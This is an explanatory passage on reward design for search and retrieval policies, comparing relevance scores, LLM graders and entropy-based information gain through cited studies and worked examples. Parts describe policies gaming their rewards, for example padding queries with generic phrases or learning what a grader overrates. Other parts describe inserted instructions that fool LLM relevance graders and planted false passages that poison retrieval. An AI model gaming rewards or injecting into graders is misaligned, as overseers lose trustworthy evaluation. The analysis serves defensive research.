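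A developer can also ask a language model to grade the document. The basic prompt that Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* has four grades:

- 3: the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer
- 2: it has some answer, but an unclear or buried one
- 1: it seems related but does not answer the query
- 0: it has nothing to do with the query

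The grader has no gold answer and judges only whether the passage appears to contain an answer. Grading 4,222 passages this way cost $2.63 with Llama 3 70B and $29.49 with GPT-4, at mid-2024 prices.

### From a score to a reward

The most direct use is to reward a model for rewriting queries. Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *RaFe*, give each rewrite q′ the average reranker score of the documents it retrieves:

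S(q, q′) = (1/|D′|) Σ M(q, d′),

where D′ is the set of retrieved documents and M is the reranker. M compares each document with the original query q. If it used the rewrite instead, the policy could ask for something easy, such as "king", and earn a high score for perfect matches.

Mao and colleagues either use S directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, or label rewrites with above-average scores as good and train the model to prefer them. On average, 46.1% of the top five results for good rewrites contained the answer, compared with 41.4% for the original queries and 30.7% for bad rewrites.

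The effect on final answers was smaller. When the system merged and reranked the results of the original query and two rewrites, exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, rose from 43.2% to 46.8%. A rewriter trained only to imitate examples already reached 45.8%, so the relevance reward accounted for about one point of the gain. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 52.9%, and the imitation-only rewriter reached 51.9%.

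A policy that searches several times may need a reward for each search. *SmartSearch* (2026) argues that a reward based only on the final outcome gives too little guidance on the steps in between. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, reward each search with an information gain minus a redundancy penalty:

gain = average over the needed documents of max(c − m, 0)

penalty = share of the retrieved documents that an earlier search had already returned

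For each needed document, c is its similarity to the closest result of the current search, and m is its highest similarity to any result of an earlier search.

Suppose answering the Hanover question requires one document that names William IV as the last king and another that gives the date of his death. If the first search has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 to these documents, its gain is (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45. If a second search raises the second similarity to 0.9, its gain is (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4. Repeating the first search would produce no gain and incur the full penalty of 1.

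With a 3-billion-parameter model, StepSearch reached an exact-match score of 0.329 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.272 for an earlier method that rewarded only the final result. StepSearch also added a reward for good search keywords and used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step reward.

The gain in StepSearch requires gold documents. Many rewards for intermediate steps require something similar. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists one that checks whether the model's notes on the retrieved text contain the gold answer. In live use, a developer could replace similarity to the gold documents with relevance to the question.

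The same reward can teach a policy when to stop searching if each search carries a penalty. Suppose the best relevance score so far is 0.60 after one search, 0.80 after two and 0.82 after three, and the penalty is 0.05 per search. The net rewards for the three searches are 0.55, 0.15 and −0.03, so the policy should stop after two. Without the penalty, another search could never reduce the total reward, so the policy would have no reason to stop before its budget ran out. The designer has to set the penalty without knowing how much a relevance gain of 0.05 improves accuracy. The relevance reward also gives no credit for answering immediately when the model already knows the answer.

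### Relevance and utility

Zhang, Tang and colleagues define relevance as how closely a document relates to the topic of a query, and utility as how much it contributes to generating the answer. For a single document, utility can be written as

u(d) = P(correct | question and d) − P(correct | question alone).

If a model answers the Hanover question correctly 30% of the time unaided and 90% of the time with a passage about William IV's death, the passage has a utility of 0.6. For a model that always answers correctly unaided, the same passage has a utility of zero, though its relevance score is unchanged. A passage about George III's death could have almost as high a relevance score but negative utility.

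Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested several kinds of relevance label. For each question, they computed a retrieval score from the labels and checked whether questions with higher scores also got better answers from an answering model that read 50 retrieved documents. Their own method, eRAG, gives the answering model one document at a time and labels the document by how well the resulting answer matches the gold answer.

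They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares the order of every pair of questions. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.35 means that the two measures order about 68% of pairs the same way, while 0.03 means about 51%. These are the results for documents retrieved with BM25, when the retrieval score is the average label:

| Task | Contains the answer | Human evidence labels | Graded by Mistral 7B | eRAG |
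|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | – | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (dialogue) | – | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.50 |

Across two retrievers and six ways of combining the labels, tau ranged from 0.30 to 0.64 for eRAG, 0.22 to 0.41 for labels that check whether a document contains the answer, and −0.04 to 0.19 for the Mistral grades.

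Two features of the experiment may make relevance look worse than it is. The human labels covered whole Wikipedia articles, and Salemi and Zamani counted every passage in a marked article as relevant, including ones unrelated to the question. The answering model had only 60 million parameters, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

eRAG does well partly because it tests each document on the model that will use it. But it needs gold answers, as do the labels that check for the answer, so neither can supply a reward in live use. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar test where gold answers exist. They train a retriever to prefer documents that make the gold answer more probable, which improved performance by an average of 5.2% over the original retriever.

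Tian and colleagues studied relevance as topical match, judged by people. They took 97 questions from two annual evaluations of search systems, in 2019 and 2020, and had Llama 3 8B answer them with up to 15 passages. They measured relevance with nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list. They scored each answer by its similarity to the closest passage the judges had marked relevant, and defined utility as the relative improvement in this score over an answer written without documents.

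The correlation between relevance and utility was positive but small, and it shrank as the number of documents grew. On average, five passages that judges marked relevant still improved answers by 12.5% on the 2019 questions and 15.0% on the 2020 questions, while five passages marked non-relevant made them 0.6% and 1.5% worse. Some highly relevant sets of documents gave little benefit, but Tian and colleagues found no evidence of large gains from documents with low relevance. Relevance may therefore be better at ruling out useless searches than at choosing between good ones. The study measured quality by comparing answers with relevant passages rather than correct answers, so a response that copies a retrieved passage can score well even if it doesn't answer the question.

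Developers can also try to estimate utility without gold answers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues have a language model select relevant passages, write a provisional answer from them, and then label the passages that were useful for producing it. Retrievers trained on these labels did slightly worse than retrievers trained on human labels when the test questions resembled the training data, but significantly better on other datasets. Adding human labels for 20% of the data closed the gap on familiar questions. If the provisional answer is wrong, however, the passages that support the error count as useful. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) instead estimates utility from the answering model's entropy.

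### On-topic documents without the answer

Documents that match the question but don't answer it can do more harm than unrelated ones. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this by giving a model a question and a passage without the answer, and telling it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain one. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to do so:

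DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage).

Passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down, and adding a reranker made the top few irrelevant passages even more so. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that irrelevant passages a retrieval system ranks highly also tend to mislead the answering model. A relevance reward therefore tends to favour the most harmful of the documents that lack the answer.

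They then placed distracting passages next to a gold passage, which contained the answer. A passage with an effect below 0.2 counts as weak and one above 0.8 as hard:

| Model | Gold passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |

In one example, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the gold passage gave the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. According to the distractor, it is a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but a 3-billion-parameter model still gave that film as its answer. This distractor would probably get a high relevance score, since it names the song, the singer and a film.

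The damage also depends on the answering model, and training that model can reduce it. After Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on hard distractors, it answered 49.7% of one set of web questions correctly, compared with 42.1% after training on ordinary search results.

### Random documents

Relevance would be a poor guide to utility if unrelated documents improved answers. Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) reported that adding random passages raised accuracy by up to about 35%. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced this effect under the original conditions, then traced most of it to the prompt and the limit on answer length.

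Under the original prompt, Llama 3 had to answer in at most five tokens (words or parts of words) or write "NO-RES" if it found no answer, and its output was cut off after 15 tokens. It answered 14.6% of questions correctly with only the gold passage and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. The 14.6% had little to do with the documents, because 73.6% of the model's outputs were placeholder text such as a row of underscores.

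Mazuryk and colleagues then used each model's normal chat format, removed the restrictive instructions and allowed 100 tokens. Llama 3 reached 87.0% accuracy with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages added. Across five models, adding the random passages lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a different wording of the prompt, Qwen 2.5 still gained about two points, but the other models did not.

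Their reproduction of the original setup also lets us compare random and distracting passages directly. With the gold passage placed closest to the question, Llama 2 scored 56.5% with that passage alone, 55.9% with ten random passages added and 37.1% with ten distracting ones. Together with the results from Amiraz and colleagues, this suggests that utility does not rise steadily with relevance. Unrelated passages do little harm, passages that almost answer the question do the most harm, and passages that answer it help. A policy that learns to replace unrelated passages with ones that almost answer the question would raise its relevance reward but lower its accuracy.

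### False, outdated and redundant documents

Relevance scores don't measure whether a document is accurate. A page that gives William IV's date of death as 20 June 1820 gets the same BM25 score as the same page with the correct year, because the query contains neither year. Embedding models and rerankers also compare the document only with the query. The scale that Alaofi and colleagues used measures whether a passage contains the exact answer, but not whether that answer is true. A language model might detect an error if it could answer the question without a search, but searches are most needed for questions it can't answer.

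Outdated documents cause the same problem. If a user asks who the prime minister is, an article from ten years ago may match the question as closely as one from this morning. A developer can add a bonus for recent pages, but the bonus would favour new quiz pages over old encyclopedia entries when a user asks about the House of Hanover.

Attackers can exploit the fact that a relevant passage may be false. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) describes earlier attacks that lead a model to a wrong answer by planting a false passage for the retriever to find. When the attackers could not inspect the retriever, they put the expected query at the start of the passage.

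Redundant documents are a problem when the system scores each document separately. Suppose five passages all identify William IV as the last Hanoverian king, and each has a relevance score of 0.9. Replacing two of them with passages that give the date of his death, each scored 0.7, lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.82, even though only the new set answers the question. The RaFe reward has this weakness because it averages scores over documents.

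StepSearch penalizes a policy for retrieving the same document twice. The penalty needs no gold label, but it would miss the same paragraph copied on two websites. Redundancy may also help explain why relevance predicts performance less well as the number of documents grows. Salemi and Zamani saw this decline even with eRAG, and attribute it to labeling each document separately when the model uses them all together.

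### Queries written to raise the score

A policy can also raise a similarity score by changing the query. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to rewrite captions so that an image search system would find the matching picture. When the reward was similarity between the rewritten caption and the correct image, the model began adding generic phrases such as "real-world environment" and "atmosphere and mood". Similarity to the correct image rose throughout training, but the share of queries for which the system ranked that image first fell steadily.

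The reason is visible in the dot product. Let μ be the average of all image vectors in the collection, and write each image as z = μ + z̃, where z̃ is what distinguishes it from the others. Then

q · z = q · μ + q · z̃.

Generic words increase q · μ, which raises every image's score by the same amount and doesn't change their order. But they also take the place of more specific words in the query, which makes the ranking worse.

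GRAPE solves this by rewarding the rank r of the correct image among N candidates:

reward = 1 − 2(r − 1)/(N − 1),

which gives 1 for first place and −1 for last. On one set of Chinese captions, the trained rewriter put the correct image first for 53.3% of queries, compared with 49.8% for the same kind of model without this training. But the rank reward requires someone to have identified the correct image. Without that label, a developer could subtract the query's average score over a random sample of images, which would remove the q · μ term but not other errors in the embedding model.

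Scoring documents against the original query, as RaFe does, also blocks this shortcut. The policy can then change only which documents are retrieved, but it may still learn the reranker's particular mistakes. *QReason* (2026) warns that a rewriter trained with a single fixed reranker may overfit to its preferences and produce queries that raise the score but have little to do with the real evidence. It adds a second reward for rewrites consistent with gold passages, so this protection also depends on labels.

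### Fooling relevance graders

Language models that grade relevance tend to be too generous. Alaofi and colleagues compared several with human judges, who marked 33% of the passages as relevant (grade 2 or 3). These are the results for the basic prompt:

| Grader | Share it marked relevant | "Relevant" labels that were right | "Not relevant" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 92% |
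| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 49% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 84% |

The graders do better than random guessing, which would get 33% of the "relevant" labels and 67% of the others right. Their low grades are more reliable than their high ones, which again suggests using relevance to penalize poor searches rather than to reward those that appear excellent.

The models in the table are old, but the problem persists. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Mackenzie, 2026) found that graders built on different models consistently overrated passages that did not meet the user's need, often with high confidence. They did this whether they scored one passage at a time or compared two. Passage length and superficial word matches also affected the grades.

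Word matches appear to cause many of the errors. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly marked relevant contained 80% of the query words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. Alaofi and colleagues tested this directly by inserting query words into random and irrelevant passages, which strongly influenced the grades. Inserting instructions to mark the passage as relevant also worked on some models.

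*Illusions of Relevance*, by contrast, found that inserting the query or its keywords had little or no effect on the two language-model graders it tested, but inserting whole sentences of other content easily fooled them. A grader's resistance to one kind of manipulation is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that an attacker who knows which automatic grader is in use could get a search system to score much higher with that grader than with human assessors. A policy in training can acquire similar knowledge without any intent to deceive, because each reward gives it a little information about what the grader scores highly. The policy usually can't edit web pages, but it can learn which queries return pages that the grader overrates.

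### The case for relevance

Relevance scores are quick to compute. Mao and colleagues needed 0.67 hours to produce reranker feedback for 30,000 training examples, but 78 hours to produce feedback by having a language model answer the questions and checking its answers against gold answers. With merged and reranked search results, the query rewriter trained on reranker scores reached 52.9% on Natural Questions, compared with 52.4% for the best one trained on correctness. On FreshQA, which includes questions about changing facts, the figures were 64.9% and 64.1%. These differences are too small to show that relevance is the better reward, but they show that it can compete with correctness when training is limited.

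A relevance score from a frozen reranker also doesn't change when the answering model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The policy can raise the reward only by retrieving different documents, and a developer can read those documents to see what the policy has learned.

Better retrievers generally lead to better answers. On 6,980 questions, Tian and colleagues found that five documents chosen by MonoT5 improved answer quality by 9.4%, compared with 6.2% for five chosen by BM25. MonoT5 also did better on the 2020 questions (15.5% to 12.0%), but the two were about equal on the 2019 questions. Zhou and Chen found the same general pattern for question answering but not for other tasks. On a set of health claims, for example, an older retriever gave better results than a leading one, even though the leading one was better at finding documents with the answer.

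These average gains are compatible with weak correlations on individual questions. Whether a model answers correctly depends heavily on the question's difficulty and on what the model already knows, which hides much of the documents' effect. Policy-gradient training partly avoids this problem when it compares several rollouts for the same question. The correlations from Salemi and Zamani and from Tian and colleagues were calculated across different questions, so they don't directly measure how well relevance would rank rollouts for the same question.

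## Entropy reduction as a reward

Entropy reduction measures how much a document narrows the range of answers a model gives, so unlike a relevance score, it depends on which model reads the document. It can also reward asking the user a question, since the user's reply narrows the range in the same way.

### Realised and expected gain

The system can compute the realised information gain, the fall in the entropy H of the model's belief about the answer, only after the document or the reply arrives. When the policy chooses an action, it can at best estimate the expected information gain, which averages over everything the action might return:

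expected gain = H(belief before) − E[H(belief after)].

Suppose eight candidates are equally likely, so the entropy is 3 bits. A yes-or-no question that splits them four and four always leaves four candidates, or 2 bits, so it gains 1 bit. A question about a single candidate usually gains much less. The reply is no seven times in eight, which leaves seven candidates and gains only 0.19 bits, and yes one time in eight, which gains all 3 bits. The expected gain is 0.54 bits.

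A yes-or-no question has an expected gain of at most 1 bit, because the reply has at most 1 bit of entropy. Unreliable replies lower the gain. If the user gives the wrong reply 10% of the time, the even split gains only 0.53 bits, about as much as the lopsided question gains from a truthful reply.

### Why a single observation can raise entropy

Lindley proposed expected entropy reduction as a measure of information in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), building on Claude Shannon's work. For a perfect Bayesian reasoner, the expected reduction is never negative. The reasoner's possible beliefs after an observation, weighted by their probabilities, average to the belief held before it. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of that average is at least as large as the average of the entropies. The expected reduction is zero only when the observation has no bearing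 on the answer.

One particular observation can still raise entropy. Suppose the model gives 1837 a probability of 90% and 1820 a probability of 10% as the year the last Hanoverian king died. It then opens a page that gives the right year 90% of the time and the other year 10% of the time. Bayes' rule leads to these results:

| Year on the page | Probability | Belief in 1837 afterwards | Entropy afterwards | Realised gain |
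|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1837 | 82% | 98.8% | 0.10 bits | 0.37 bits |
| 1820 | 18% | 50% | 1.00 bits | −0.53 bits |

The average gain is 0.21 bits, but the model's uncertainty increases almost one time in five. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) distinguishes two quantities called information gain. Mutual information is never negative, but the reduction in entropy from one prior to one posterior, which cognitive scientists usually study, can be.

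Hu and colleagues consider negative gains useful in training because they penalize searches that return confusing or misleading documents. In the table, however, the negative gain comes from a correct update on a page worth opening. Averaged over many rollouts, the reward still favours opening the page, but a single rollout may be penalized for a good decision.

A developer could avoid negative rewards by using the KL divergence between the new belief and the old one, which is never negative and has the same average of 0.21 bits. But it rewards every change in belief. Moving from 90% to 50% earns 0.74 bits and moving back earns another 0.53, whereas the two entropy reductions would cancel. A policy could therefore collect reward by moving back and forth.

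### How the gains add up

This cancellation is a general property. If the entropy is 1.5 bits at the start, 1.2 after one search and 0.47 after another, the gains are 0.3 and 0.73, and their sum is the total fall of 1.03 bits. The intermediate values always drop out:

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ.

Rewarding the entropy reduction at each step therefore amounts to rewarding a low final entropy, but it also lets training credit the particular search that lowered the entropy. The total reward is the same whether the policy reaches that final entropy in two searches or ten, so the designer must penalize each search, as with relevance scores.

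The gains from successive searches add up only if each search starts from the belief that the previous one left. The training algorithm that Hu and colleagues use measures the gain from each search's documents relative to the question alone, so its gains need not add up. They illustrate this with a question about the city where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed. One document names the band, Buzzcocks, and another says that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. The two documents together produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, because neither is much use without the other.

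A source also has at least as high an expected gain as any degraded version of it, such as a snippet cut from an article. Like the guarantee against expected losses, this assumes ideal updating. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a real language model may keep its earlier answer despite new evidence.

### Exact entropy on tables

In a table of candidates, a system can compute entropy without estimating anything. Yun, Schouten and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Sherlock Your Queries*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called SherlockLLM to find a target by asking yes-or-no questions. One task was to find a number among 100 consecutive integers, and another was to find one of 36 characters described by nine attributes, as in the board game Guess Who. All candidates start out equally likely and a simulated user replies truthfully, so each reply simply removes some of them. With n candidates left,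 a question's expected gain is

log₂ n − (p_yes log₂ n_yes + p_no log₂ n_no),

where n_yes and n_no are the numbers that each reply would leave, and p_yes and p_no are their shares of n.

SherlockLLM found the number in 99% of games, asking 7.62 questions on average. A program that always asked the most informative question needed an average of 6.64. In Guess Who, training raised SherlockLLM's success rate from 46% to 100%, and it averaged 6.25 questions, compared with 5.22 for the program.

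The reward combined the average gain per question with a bonus for finding the target and a penalty for each turn. Yun and colleagues kept the bonus and removed the other parts one at a time in Guess Who:

| Reward, in addition to the success bonus | Success rate | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 99% | 7.55 |
| Penalty per turn | 99% | 6.19 |
| Both | 100% | 6.25 |

They conclude that the combination is more robust, but the evidence is a difference of one percentage point in success rate. Information gain seems to add little to a plain incentive to finish quickly when the system can check the final result, as it can in a game.

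For photographs of faces, Yun and colleagues considered a direct estimate of entropy impractical and fell back on a softer score. After each reply, a retrieval model ranks all the images, and the question earns

log(previous rank of the target) − log(new rank of the target).

The logarithm of the rank would equal the entropy if every image from the top of the ranking down to the target were equally likely and the rest were impossible. It also gives more weight to progress near the top. Moving from rank 13 to rank 3 earns 2.1 bits, while moving from 53 to 43 earns only 0.3. The GRAPE reward is linear in rank, so it is the same for both moves.

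With this score, success rose from 36% to 90% on a set of 100 images and from 23% to 69% on a set of 500. Some truthful replies still worsened the target's rank. In one search, learning that the target did not have black hair moved it from 27th to 32nd place because the retrieval model's similarity scores are noisy. The rank score also requires knowing the target, so it could not serve as a reward when a user's target is unknown.

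### Estimating entropy for free text

A language model can word an answer in countless ways, so no table of candidates exists. Hu and colleagues estimate the entropy from samples:

1. Sample 12 short answers from the model given only the question, and another 12 given the question and the retrieved documents.
2. Within each set, take every pair of answers and have a separate language-inference model judge whether each one entails the other. If both directions pass a threshold, link the pair.
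3. Treat all answers connected by links, directly or through other answers, as one group.
4. Add up the probabilities that the answering model assigns to the answers in each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.
5. Subtract the entropy with the documents from the entropy without them.

Suppose the answers sampled for the Hanover question without documents have total probabilities of 0.30 for 1837 and 0.15 each for 1820 and 1830. Dividing each total by their sum, 0.60, gives the 50%, 25% and 25% shares used in the earlier entropy calculation.

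Each step can introduce errors. One mistaken link between an 1837 answer and an 1830 answer merges both groups and makes the model look more certain than it is. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long answer counts for less than a short one with the same meaning. Hu and colleagues limit this by telling the model to output only the answer. Sampling can also miss rare answers. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time has a 54% chance of not appearing in 12 samples.

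To choose how many answers to sample, Hu and colleagues treated an entropy estimate from 64 answers as the true value and compared estimates from fewer answers with it. With 12 answers, the average error was below 0.02, and adding more reduced it only slowly. This shows that 12 answers give nearly the same estimate as 64, but not that either estimate is close to the model's true entropy, since both rely on the same inference model.

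The estimate takes a lot of computation. With 12 answers in each set, a single search requires 264 entailment judgements. Over 300 training steps on eight GPUs, computing the reward took 226 of the average step's 472 seconds. This made training take 1.9 times as long and added about 150 GPU-hours, even though the reward that Hu and colleagues finally trained on uses the gold answer instead of the entropy. The trained policy runs without these calculations, but a system that kept learning from users' questions would have to keep doing them.

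### Entropy from a single answer

A method that needs less compute generates one answer and measures the model's uncertainty at each token. It calculates entropy from the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary, so it needs neither repeated samples nor an inference model. But it counts uncertainty about wording as uncertainty about the answer. A model that splits its probability between "20 June" and "June 20" has a high token entropy and a semantic entropy of zero.

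*Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* uses token entropy to compute Grounding Generation Utility (GroGU), which is the model's confidence in its answer with the documents minus its confidence without them. Averaging entropy over all tokens can mislead. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked who hosted the quiz show *They Think It's All Over*. Given a passage without the answer, it wrote a full sentence naming Jonathan Ross, with an average entropy of 0.466. Given the right passage, it correctly named Nick Hancock and Lee Mack, with a higher average of 0.569. The wrong answer looked more certain because it repeated the title from the question, and copied words are easy to predict.

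The KeyEntropy version of the metric leaves out such tokens. It scores the same answer with and without the document, keeps only the tokens whose entropy differs by more than 0.05, and averages the entropy they have when the document is present. If no token qualifies, it uses the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy. KeyEntropy was 1.024 for the wrong answer and 0.569 for the right one.

The main test used two sets of documents for each question. One set combined a gold passage with four random passages, and the other combined the same gold passage with the four passages that a retriever ranked highest. The test kept only questions that the model answered correctly with exactly one of the sets. This left 244 questions for Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and 414 for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). A score agrees with the outcome on a question if it ranks the set that led to the correct answer higher.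 Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of questions.

| Score used to choose between the sets | Phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| KeyEntropy | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Average token entropy | 0.295 | 0.348 |
| Average relevance | −0.525 | −0.551 |
| Always choose the random passages | 0.525 | 0.551 |

A tau of 0.320 means that KeyEntropy chose correctly 66% of the time, and 0.377 means 69%. The last row comes from the paper's counts: the set with random passages led to the correct answer on 186 of the 244 questions for Phi-4 and 321 of the 414 for Qwen. Relevance does so badly because it always prefers the retrieved passages. KeyEntropy does contain information about which documents help, but on these questions, ignoring the model and always choosing the set with random passages would have done better. With two 32-billion-parameter models,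 the KeyEntropy tau fell to 0.288 and 0.186.

Another test supports the idea that utility depends on the reader. Each model received the same ten passages, with the gold one first, fifth or last. Choosing the order by Qwen's own KeyEntropy raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 69.3%, while choosing it by Phi-4's KeyEntropy gave 66.3%.

The metric also worked as a training signal. For each question in a conversation, the developers took 25 rewrites, retrieved ten documents with each, and trained a rewriter to prefer the rewrites with the highest GroGU. With Phi-4 as both the rewriter and the answering model, and BM25 as the retriever, accuracy on one set of conversations rose from 56.4% to 65.8%. With a rewriter trained to imitate randomly chosen rewrites, accuracy was only 57.2%. The training needed no labels except for 100 questions with known gold documents, which the developers used to set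 the two thresholds.

These comparisons are all between different documents for the same question, so the entropy without documents is constant and the developers could ignore it. But a policy that decides whether to search at all needs that value. The paper suggests a way to compute it but does not test the method.

### Relevance as an upper limit on information gain

Relevance and entropy reduction are separate signals, but under some assumptions one limits the other. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching*, prove that

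expected gain ≤ Δ_max × (expected probability that the results are relevant),

where Δ_max is the largest change of belief that relevant results can cause, measured by KL divergence. If relevant results shift the belief by at most 2 bits and a query has a 30% chance of finding any, its expected gain is at most 0.6 bits.

The proof uses three assumptions:

- The policy chooses the query before seeing the results, and the query itself reveals nothing about the answer.
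- The belief after a search is a mixture of the belief the model would hold if the results were relevant and the one it would hold if they were not, and irrelevant results leave the belief practically unchanged.
- Relevant results change the belief by an amount between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum.

Because KL divergence is convex, the change in the mixture is at most the weighted average of the changes from relevant and irrelevant results. Irrelevant results cause almost no change, so the upper bound is roughly the probability of relevance times Δ_max.

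High relevance therefore allows a gain but does not guarantee one. At a relevance of 90%, the limit in the example rises to 1.8 bits, but the actual gain could be far smaller. The limit can also be very loose. If the model initially gives the true answer a probability of one in a thousand, becoming certain of it is a change of about 10 bits, and Δ_max must be at least that large.

Yu and colleagues call a search result "relevant" only if it contains new evidence about the task, so a second copy of a perfect document counts as irrelevant. This meaning is narrower than the one used in a relevance score. They can't observe this property directly, so they have a language model grade the search snippets from 0 to 10 and assume that results with higher grades are more likely to contain new evidence.

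The assumption about irrelevant results is the hardest to accept. Amiraz and colleagues found that passages on the right topic but without the answer often changed a model's response, and such a passage can lower entropy while supporting a wrong answer. The limit is most believable for results unrelated to the question. It gives a reason to avoid searches that are unlikely to find anything relevant, but doesn't help choose between promising ones.

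### Information and its value for a decision

Lindley's measure was designed for experiments meant to gain knowledge, not to reach decisions, but an assistant has to decide on an answer. *Changes in Utility as Information* instead defines the information in an observation as the change it makes to a decision-maker's expected utility, and notes that this too can be negative for a single observation. Entropy reduction is the special case in which the task is to assign a probability to every possible answer, and the utility is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true one.

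If a final answer is either right or wrong, the best decision is to give the most probable answer, and the value of a question is how much it raises the chance that this answer is right. With eight equally likely candidates, that chance is 1/8. A question that splits the candidates evenly raises it to 1/4, since four remain. A question that splits them seven and one also raises it to 1/4, because the model is certain one time in eight and otherwise guesses among seven. The two questions are therefore equally valuable if the model must answer next, even though the first reduces entropy by 1 bit and the second by an average of 0.54 bits.

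Splitting the candidates evenly is better than asking about one candidate at a time only when more questions follow. With eight equally likely candidates, three even splits identify the right one with certainty, while three questions about single candidates raise the chance of a correct answer to only 1/2. Information gain is therefore a reasonable guide early in a conversation but a poor one for the last question before the answer.

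An observation can even be informative without improving the assistant's decision. Opening the page about the Hanoverian king has an expected gain of 0.21 bits, but the model's accuracy is 90% with or without it. If the page gives 1837, the model's answer doesn't change, and if it gives 1820, the two years become equally likely. Opening the page becomes useful if the assistant may stop without answering and the penalty for a wrong answer is large enough. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for stopping, opening the page raises the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.78, because the assistant can stop when the years are equally likely.

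### Clarifying questions that help and ones that don't

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask clarifying questions for an agent that handles customer requests with software tools. The ideal objective is the expected fall in entropy over the user's possible goals, but computing it would require considering every possible goal and reply. They instead reward the increase in the log-probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal, averaged over the words of the goal. The reward is zero if the model doesn't ask a question. Like the image score in *Sherlock Your Queries*, this reward requires knowing the target.

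Across five agents, the trained questioner improved the success rate by an average of 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. In a smaller comparison with one agent, the success rate was 15.4% without questions, 17.8% with this questioner, and 13.2% with one trained on a judge model's assessment of the questions. Deng and colleagues also had to make the simulated user stricter during training, because the model could have earned the reward with generic questions if the user revealed the goal in reply to any question.

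A question can teach the assistant about the user without helping it choose a better action. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers may reveal a lot about the user but cannot help choose the flight, whereas asking when the user has to arrive can settle the choice. The paper traces this distinction between information and its value to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966).

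Howard's theory assumes that the decision-maker makes the best use of whatever it learns. Huang and colleagues measure the value for the policy they are actually training:

value of a question = expected utility if the agent asks it − expected utility if the agent carries on as it would have.

They estimate the value of asking a question by running the rest of the conversation several times with the question and several times without it, from the same point and with the same hidden user goal. The value can be negative even when asking carries no penalty, because the agent may misuse the reply. It also changes during training, rising as the agent gets better at using replies and falling as it gets better at managing without them. A small model learns to predict the value and, during training, directs the agent towards questions worth trying.

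To compare value with information, Huang and colleagues replaced this prediction with an estimate of information gain and left the rest of the training unchanged. Compared with training without either kind of guidance, information gain improved results in four of six settings but lowered them by 3.3 points on airline tasks and 2.0 points on telecom tasks. Value guidance did better than information gain in all six. Informative questions may have used up turns that the agent needed for the task. The two losses are small for an experiment with three random seeds, but they fit the idea that information and value sometimes differ.

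The value of a question is also harder to observe than its information gain. To measure that value, Huang and colleagues needed simulated users, so that they could replay a conversation from the same point, and a way to score how each replay ended. A live assistant can't replay a conversation and usually gets no score at the end, but it can still estimate how much its own entropy fell.

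## When entropy falls and the answer is wrong

A live assistant can measure how far its entropy fell, but not whether it moved towards the right answer. Suppose A is the correct answer to a question, while B and C are wrong. The model reads either a misleading page that states B as plain fact or a cautious page that gives sound but incomplete evidence for A:

| | A (correct) | B | C | Entropy | Entropy reduction |
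|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 bits | – |
| After the misleading page | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.43 bits | 1.06 bits |
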